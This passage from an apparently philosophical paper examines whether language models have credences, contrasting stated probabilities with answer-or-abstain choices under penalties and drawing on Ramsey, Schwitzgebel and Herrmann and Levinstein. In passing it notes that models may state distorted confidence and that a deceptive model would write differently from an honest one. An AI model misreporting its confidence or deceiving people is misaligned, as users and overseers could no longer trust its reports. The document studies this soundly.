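A probe can estimate a probability without relying on what the model states, but this may not be the probability on which the model acts, because researchers usually train probes to predict the truth rather than the model's choices. Sobotka and colleagues explicitly define an internal belief as the most accurate information that a simple probe can extract at the moment of choice.

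Suppose that a model's activations contain a barometer reading and a measure of cloud cover. A probe trained on past weather learns to weigh the two and outputs a 0.7 chance of rain. The model itself may give the clouds too much weight and behave as though the chance were 0.5, or it may never combine the two measurements. The probe shows that the activations contain enough information to justify 0.7, but not that the model has a credence of 0.7, so a choice that would be wrong at 0.7 isn't necessarily a failure to act on a belief.

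A probe that fails is just as hard to interpret. In the grid experiment, the probes identified the model's position less accurately after it had reasoned, although its moves had become more consistent. The probes read only the last three tokens of the reasoning, and the model could still use the map in the prompt, so their errors don't show that it had lost track of its position.

Changing a model's activations provides stronger evidence, but the resulting change in behaviour doesn't show what those activations represent. The direction that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found could represent a belief about the game, a preference for cooperating or a tendency to output one of the two words. The direction that Kumaran and colleagues used to control Gemma's abstentions is ambiguous in the same way.

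Varying the payoffs would help distinguish these. Suppose an intervention raises a model's credence in its answer from 0.6 to 0.8. At a stated threshold of 0.75, the model should switch from abstaining to answering. At 0.5 it should answer both before and after the intervention, and at 0.9 it should abstain both times. An intervention that only makes the model more willing to answer would increase its answers at all three thresholds, including 0.9.

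## What the gap implies for attributing credences

Economists pay people for reports to learn what they believe. Inferring a belief from a report requires three premises: the reporter wants the payoff, she knows which report has the highest expected payoff at each credence, and she acts on both. If all three hold and the rule is proper, only a credence of 0.7 can produce a report of 0.7, so an observer can infer the belief from the report. An answer-or-abstain task supports a coarser inference. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, someone who answers must have a credence above 0.9.

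Suppose a language model answers a factual question and gives a probability of 0.6 that its answer is right. In a separate conversation, it correctly explains that under these payoffs a reporter should abstain unless she is more than 90% sure. It then gets the original question with the payoffs attached and answers. At a credence of 0.6, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, while abstaining scores 0.

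Inferring the model's credence from its choice gives a value above 0.9, but the model stated 0.6. If a student did this, we would naturally guess that she hadn't understood the rule. The model's explanation seems to rule that out, so we apparently can't assume that the model acts on what it wants and understands. But this diagnosis itself assumes that the model wants the points, that 0.6 is its credence, and that it has a single credence at all. Each of these assumptions can be denied, and each denial leads to a different interpretation of the case.

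Some apparent cases of the gap will disappear when the model is asked repeatedly. A language model picks each word at random from a weighted range of options, so both the 0.6 and the decision to answer are single draws from many possible outputs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that the user can also sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature. If a model gives answering a probability of 0.6 and abstaining 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, it will answer 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 55% of the time at 2, and practically always as the temperature approaches zero. Keeling and Street suggest keeping the training temperature, sampling from the full range of words and looking at many trials, though they add that nobody has explained why the spread of answers should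 track a credence. So suppose the model in the example states about 0.6, and answers, nearly every time.

### What a credence is supposed to be

Frank Ramsey proposed in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" that the odds at which a person would bet measure her degree of belief, but he saw that offering the bet might change her opinion. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* develops a similar worry into a general objection. A person's credence in an event can differ from her credence that the event would happen if she bet on it. Someone may be 90% sure that she will sleep well tonight but much less sure that she would with a thousand pounds riding on it, so the odds she accepts will understate her credence.

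A language model can be in the same position, because it is betting on whether its own answer is correct. In Arghal and colleagues' delegation game, gpt-oss-120b got fewer mathematics questions right than when it answered them outside the game. A model may therefore reasonably have a different credence in an answer it gives under a penalty than in one it gives without a penalty.

By 1929 Ramsey, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, had dropped the psychological reading of his theory and treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility. Economists today mostly take a similar view, on which an agent has a certain credence if that number, together with some set of goals, makes the agent's choices the best available. On this behaviourist view, a model's statement "0.6" is one more piece of output. If the model's choices form a consistent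 pattern, its credence is whatever the pattern implies; otherwise it has none.

Mentalists hold that a credence is a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour. Statements and choices are both evidence about that state, and either can mislead. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models mean it in this sense, because the evidence they cite is stated probabilities and the share of repeated answers that agree, rather than consistent choices. Keeling and Street conclude that language models plausibly have such states, but that the evidence was inconclusive in 2024. They add that even if models have credences, most published attributions could be false, because the measurement methods may not track those credences.

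Some critics of the betting account go further and treat degree of belief as a primitive notion, justified by its role in theories of rational choice rather than defined in terms of behaviour. The mentalist still has to explain how an observer could tell which of a given model's outputs reveal its degrees of belief.

### A higher credence than the stated one

On one reading, the model is much surer than it states. It wants the points, understands the rule and acts on both, so its choice is good evidence that its credence is above 0.9, and the 0.6 it states is wrong. This can happen because a stated probability is a piece of text, and training shapes text in ways that need not track anything else in the model. Yamin and colleagues note that fine-tuning may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. If the people who rate a model's responses prefer modest ones, the model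 will learn to write modest numbers. GPT-5-nano's results on school arithmetic in RiskEval fit this pattern.

Raising the penalty for wrong answers tests for a hidden credence, because a model guided by one should stop answering when the penalty gets high enough. A model that is 95% sure should stop once the penalty passes 19. One that still answers at a penalty of 100 must be more than 99% sure, and it is hard to see why a model with so little doubt would keep writing 0.6.

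The model's accuracy is also evidence about which credences to attribute to it. If 95% of the answers to which it gives 0.6 are right, it is attractive to think that a better estimate guides its decisions. If 60% are right, its stated probabilities are well calibrated, and someone who infers its credences from its decisions has to suppose that it reports a good estimate but acts on a worse one. That could happen, but it needs an explanation.

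An even better case is one where the model answers some of these questions and declines mostly those it would have got wrong. Yamin and colleagues looked for this sign of hidden information in medical diagnoses. This test doesn't work on a model that answers every question.

Keeling and Street show how hard it is to read the hidden credence from the probabilities the model gives to words, such as the probability of "yes" when a prompt asks whether Paris is the capital of France. The model can also agree by writing "sure" or "absolutely", so an observer must add up the probabilities of all such words. Some probability goes to irrelevant words, so she must divide by the total for relevant ones. But "probably" and "perhaps" are relevant too, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of writing "yes" with a 12% probability of writing "probably" into one degree of belief. Rephrasing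 the question also changes all the figures. These are good reasons not to treat a word probability as the model's true credence whenever it disagrees with the stated one, though a rough measure can still predict choices well.

A related possibility is that the model's credence changes with context. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends the view that people's degrees of belief can be highly sensitive to context, which would explain why someone who professes that death is not bad trembles when it is near. Our model might have a credence of 0.6 when a prompt asks about its confidence and 0.95 when it is about to answer. If so, asking for its confidence inside the payoff prompt should produce a number nearer 0.95. RiskEval's prompts did ask for it there, and the mismatch remained. A defender can reply that the shift affects only the model's choices, but without other evidence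 of the shift, this doesn't explain the mismatch.

### A credence of 0.6 and another goal

Perhaps the model is as sure as it states and doesn't want the points. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject bets and scoring rules as ways of eliciting models' beliefs for this reason. A model cannot receive the payment, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it had a bank account. Its training, however, did reward it for giving people answers. A model that values helping the user may reasonably answer when it is 60% confident and forgo the imaginary points. An observer who inferred its credence from that choice would go wrong by assuming that it wanted the payoff.

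Suppose giving any answer is worth a fixed h points to the model. Answering is then worth h − 3 points in our case, so it is the better choice when h exceeds 3. If the penalty for an error were 100 points instead, h would have to exceed 39.4.

A rival goal can also be much harder to detect. Tsakas gives a general method for constructing a goal that imitates a different belief. Suppose an agent has credence μ, and let ν be any other credence. If we multiply the agent's utilities by μ/ν where the event happens and by (1 − μ)/(1 − ν) where it does not, an agent with credence ν and these new utilities has the same preferences over every bet. With μ = 0.95 and ν = 0.6, the factors are 1.58 and 0.125. So a model that is 60% sure, but weights points by 1.58 when it is right and by 0.125 when it is wrong, will behave just like a model that is 95% sure and weights them equally. Training on tests that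 reward right answers and never penalize wrong ones might well make a model care about points in this lopsided way.

The table gives the value of answering to each of three such reporters. Abstaining is worth 0, so a reporter answers when that value is positive.

| Reporter | +1/−9 | +1/−29 | +100/−900 | +1/−9, told that the probability is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sure, takes points at face value | 0.5 | −0.5 | 50 | −3 |
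| 60% sure, values any answer at 4 points | 1 | −7 | −296 | 1 |
| 60% sure, shrugs off losses | 0.5 | −0.5 | 50 | 0.5 |

Multiplying all the points by 100 can reveal a fixed bonus, because the bonus becomes negligible relative to the stakes. It can't distinguish a reporter that is more confident from one that gives less weight to losses, because the two make the same choice on every bet. They differ only when the experimenter supplies the probability and the more confident reporter accepts that figure in place of its own. Zong and colleagues found that multiplying the payoffs barely changed behaviour, which is evidence against a moderate fixed bonus if the model was using the numbers at all.

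Models might also answer partly out of habit, even when the payoffs favor abstaining. Yamin and colleagues describe a near-rational agent that trades off expected utility against departure from a default policy, and they compare this to how developers train language models. Suppose the default is to answer 99% of the time, and the agent gives departure from it the same weight as expected score. With a credence of 0.6 and a penalty of 9, the odds of answering are 99 × e⁻³, or about 5 to 1, so the agent answers 83% of the time. At a penalty of 100, it almost never answers. A habit this strong would explain our single case but not models that keep answering up to a penalty of 100.

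One can always posit a stronger goal, but at some point saying that a model wants to answer only restates that it answers. Yamin and colleagues avoid this by letting an agent's utility depend on the action and the outcome, but not on the particular case. Otherwise the agent could prefer whatever it did in each case, and any behaviour would count as rational even if the agent had no beliefs.

If a model really has a goal, that goal should also affect its behavior in other settings. If a helpful model with a credence of 0.6 is told that the user will act on its answer without checking it, that an error will do harm, and that abstaining passes the question to an expert, it has good reason to abstain, whatever value it places on points. Kumaran and colleagues' final experiment had a similar arrangement, but it also stated the threshold outright, so we can't tell whether the described consequences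 or the stated threshold influenced the models.

### A credence that the decision does not use

A man who knows that the library closes on Mondays may still walk there on a Monday. We wouldn't conclude that he had no belief about its opening hours, or that he secretly thought it was open. He had the information, but it didn't come to mind when he set out.

The model may work out an estimate of 0.6 when a prompt asks how sure it is, but start to answer a quiz question without that estimate because nothing in the question calls it up. On this reading, the model wants the points, in whatever sense it wants anything, and understands the rule, but the premise that it acts on both is false. Wu, Tam and colleagues' success with separate prompts fits this reading well, since chaining the prompts gives the model its own confidence when it makes the decision.

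Herrmann and Levinstein give the most developed account of what it takes for a model to have a belief that it uses. They look for an internal representation of truth, or of confidence, that meets four criteria, each of which is a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate on subjects where the model ought to know the facts. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its value and negating it reverses it. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for cities and for numbers. And the model must use it in producing text.

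In their example of use, a model has to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain. Suppose researchers find the representation that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and push it towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation was functioning partly as a belief. The analogous experiment for the model that states 0.6 would in some trials raise, and in others lower, its internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and record both the number it states and whether it answers. If the stated number changes and the decision doesn't, the estimate affects only what the model says.

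Even that result wouldn't rule out a rival goal, because if a model were intent on answering, its output would also stay the same when its estimate changed. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model's output depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. They note that a deceptive model would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one but would write quite different things.

An easier way to test whether the model lacked access to its estimate or has another goal is to give it the estimate back. A model that merely lacked access should abstain when a fresh prompt contains the 0.6, whereas one with another goal should keep answering. The existing results are mixed. Chaining closed only part of the gap for Wu, Tam and colleagues' models, and most of Moon's small models hardly responded to a supplied probability, so lack of access to a number can't have been their only problem.

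This reading is too easy to defend, because any failure to act on a credence can be explained as a failure to access it. Supporting this reading would take evidence that the model already has the estimate when given the payoff prompt, without being asked for it. Probes alone can't provide that evidence, because they may compute the estimate from information that the model never combined.

### No single credence

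The remaining possibility is that the model has no credence to find. It has dispositions to write "0.6" when a prompt asks for its confidence, to explain thresholds correctly, and to answer quiz questions. Each disposition is real and fairly stable, but on this view no single number underlies them.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, defends a similar view about people. He considers someone who sincerely asserts that all races are intellectually equal but tends to act as if one were superior. Schwitzgebel holds that this person is in an in-between state, where it is not quite right either to say that he believes in intellectual equality or to deny it. This follows from Schwitzgebel's general theory in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, on which believing something is having a cluster of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways. A person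 may have only part of the cluster.

Others think there is a definite answer. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, describes and rejects the view that belief is tied above all to speech and conscious judgement, so that a person whose words and conduct conflict believes what he says. On that view, the model's credence is 0.6, whatever it chooses. Schwitzgebel also rejects this view in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, arguing that we ought to care most about how people act in the world and react to it. By that standard, a model that states 0.6 and always acts as if it were certain doesn't fully have a credence of 0.6, and a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model would have reason to agree.

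A reader's comment under *two roles for belief attribution* (2017), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, raises a good objection to in-between states. If a single half-formed state produced both the words and the conduct, it would be strange for the words to be so emphatic. Two separate, complete states would explain this better. The objection fits language models rather well, since they are often definite in each setting, as is the one that states 0.6.

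Language models also lack some of the pressures that make people's actions match their words. Someone who says one thing and does another may notice, or a friend may point it out. Herrmann and Levinstein note that, by default, a model begins each conversation in the same state, with no memory of the others. It may therefore never encounter a conflict between what it says in one conversation and what it chooses in another. They also allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different subjects. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

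They report some weak evidence for this. Other researchers found that one direction in a model's activations separates true from false statements about cities, but that the direction changes when the statements contain a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier shown that probes over 80% accurate on plain facts were only 40% to 60% accurate when the test sentences included negations. But they admit that a failed probe may only mean that researchers looked in the wrong place. They expect better methods to make researchers more likely to find a unified representation, if there is one.

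Smolin and Wilder could predict the strongest models' choices from the probabilities those models stated. This counts against the reading that speech and choice are separate dispositions, since their success would then be a coincidence. Stated probabilities predicted much less in weaker models, so the reading may be true of some models and false of others. The best evidence for it would come from an experiment in which researchers could change what a model states and what it chooses independently, and in which putting the two side by side in one conversation did not reconcile them. A single mismatch between a stated probability and a choice is not evidence for it, because every reading on offer predicts such mismatches.

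If the paper is right, the inference from report to belief fails because it assumes that there is one credence to infer, an assumption the three premises don't mention. Keeling and Street stress that researchers who attribute credences to a model mean the same kind of state that people have, playing the same part in explaining behaviour. A state that explains only what the model writes about its confidence might deserve a different name.

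### People have an excuse that models seem to lose

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's students misreported a probability shown on their screens, and nobody inferred that they had no credence about the urn. The obvious explanation is that the payment rule confused them. That explanation doesn't seem to fit a model that works out the 0.9 threshold and then ignores it. One might conclude that people have credences but misapply the rule, while the model produces words without having credences.

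This inference is too quick, because people still have credences when confusion doesn't explain their misreports. Many students who had the calculator still misreported, perhaps because they wanted to hedge or because they didn't look at it. Both explanations assume that the students had a credence and did something unexpected with it. When confusion is ruled out, the other possible explanations, for models as for people, include a rival goal and a failure to apply what one knows.

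Still, there are two reasons to treat the model's failure as more serious than the student's. First, the case for attributing credences to a student never depended on the urn experiment, since she also carries an umbrella when the sky is dark, insures her bicycle and is surprised when a likely thing doesn't happen. Experiments of this sort make up a good part of the case for a language model. Second, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can't rely on a shared evolutionary and cultural history with a model, and Keeling and Street add that a model trained to imitate human writing would report degrees of confidence whether or not it had any. Their point is slightly weaker since 2024, because models now run software and carry out tasks over many steps, which gives observers more behaviour to interpret. But the same failure still removes a larger share of the evidence for credences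 in a model than in a person.

The two kinds of failure also differ in whether an observer can still infer a credence from behaviour. A student who reports 0.7 when the chance is 0.8 has still shown that she thinks red is likely, and an observer could correct for her bias. But if a model answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.95 alike, no correction will recover its credence from those choices. If it has one, the evidence must come from somewhere else.

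The best reply on the model's behalf is that the excuse still applies to it. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. Ryle was attacking the idea that acting intelligently consists in first consulting a rule and then carrying it out. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* recounts, was a regress. Consulting a rule can itself be done well or badly, so if doing a thing well always required consulting a rule first, consulting that rule well would require consulting another, and so on without end.

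The model's explanation of the 0.9 threshold may be like the opponent's recitation. In an exercise, the model is given the probability, told that there is a decision to make and asked which option is best. With a quiz question, it gets none of this help and has to recognize for itself that the payoffs bear on what it is about to write. On Ryle's account, someone who can solve the exercise but misses this doesn't yet understand the rule in use. On that account, the same premise fails for the model as for a confused student.

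Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing facts, and Snowdon questions the division in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. The reply requires only the ordinary observation that a person can state a rule correctly and fail to apply it, so it doesn't depend on the division.

But if understanding a rule in use meant choosing as the rule recommends, nobody could understand a rule and go against it, and a student who knowingly gives up a small chance of winning for the sake of balance would count as confused. So there must be some sign of understanding other than the right choice. A person who understands a penalty will usually agree, when shown her loss, that she should have abstained, and will do better on the next question or be able to give a reason for not doing so. A model that concedes the error each time and then repeats it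 looks like Ryle's chess player. A model that replies that the user needed an answer looks more like someone with a different goal, although it can give that reason even if the reason played no part in its choice.

### Reports that take no notice of payoffs

A proper scoring rule keeps a reporter from gaining by misstating its credences, so it isn't needed if the reporter ignores gain. The stated probabilities in Yamin and colleagues' side experiment showed no sign of shifting to 0 or 1 to score better under the linear rule, and may therefore be better evidence of credence. If a model reports 0.6 whatever the reward, it didn't choose that report for the reward, so Tsakas's problem, which concerns reports chosen for their prizes, doesn't arise.

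Decision theory supports this view, because an agent's credence in an event it can't affect should stay the same whatever is at stake, and only its decisions should change. An ideal reporter with a credence of 0.6 states 0.6 at every penalty, answers when the penalty for an error is 1 point, and abstains when it is 9. RiskEval's models kept their stated confidence stable across penalties but hardly changed whether they answered or abstained. A model whose stated confidence varied with the penalty while its answers stayed the same would be in a worse position, because it would fail on both counts.

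But a report that doesn't change with the payoffs can still be worthless, because this test rules out only strategy as a source of error. A model that wrote 0.6 after every question would pass it. So would one that had learned in training to sound 20 points surer than its accuracy warrants, since that distortion would remain whatever payoffs the prompt offered. Keeling and Street quote a worry among machine-learning researchers that a model could even achieve good calibration by imitating a well-calibrated person.

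A researcher can easily check some of these without the model's cooperation. Herrmann and Levinstein use scoring rules to measure accuracy, not as incentives. They say that if a model has credences, those credences should be accurate according to a strictly proper rule on questions where the model ought to know the answer. A researcher can score the stated numbers this way without telling the model. A constant 0.6 would score worse than numbers that rise and fall with the model's accuracy, and so would an inflated scale.

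A good score would show that the model's stated 0.6 carries information about how often it is right. But a weather station's readings also carry information, and nobody thinks the station believes it will rain. Ramsey, Schwitzgebel, and Herrmann and Levinstein also require, in different ways, that the number affect what its owner does. A model that scores well but states 0.6 and answers whatever the penalty meets the easier requirement, that the number be informative, but not the requirement that it affect behavior.
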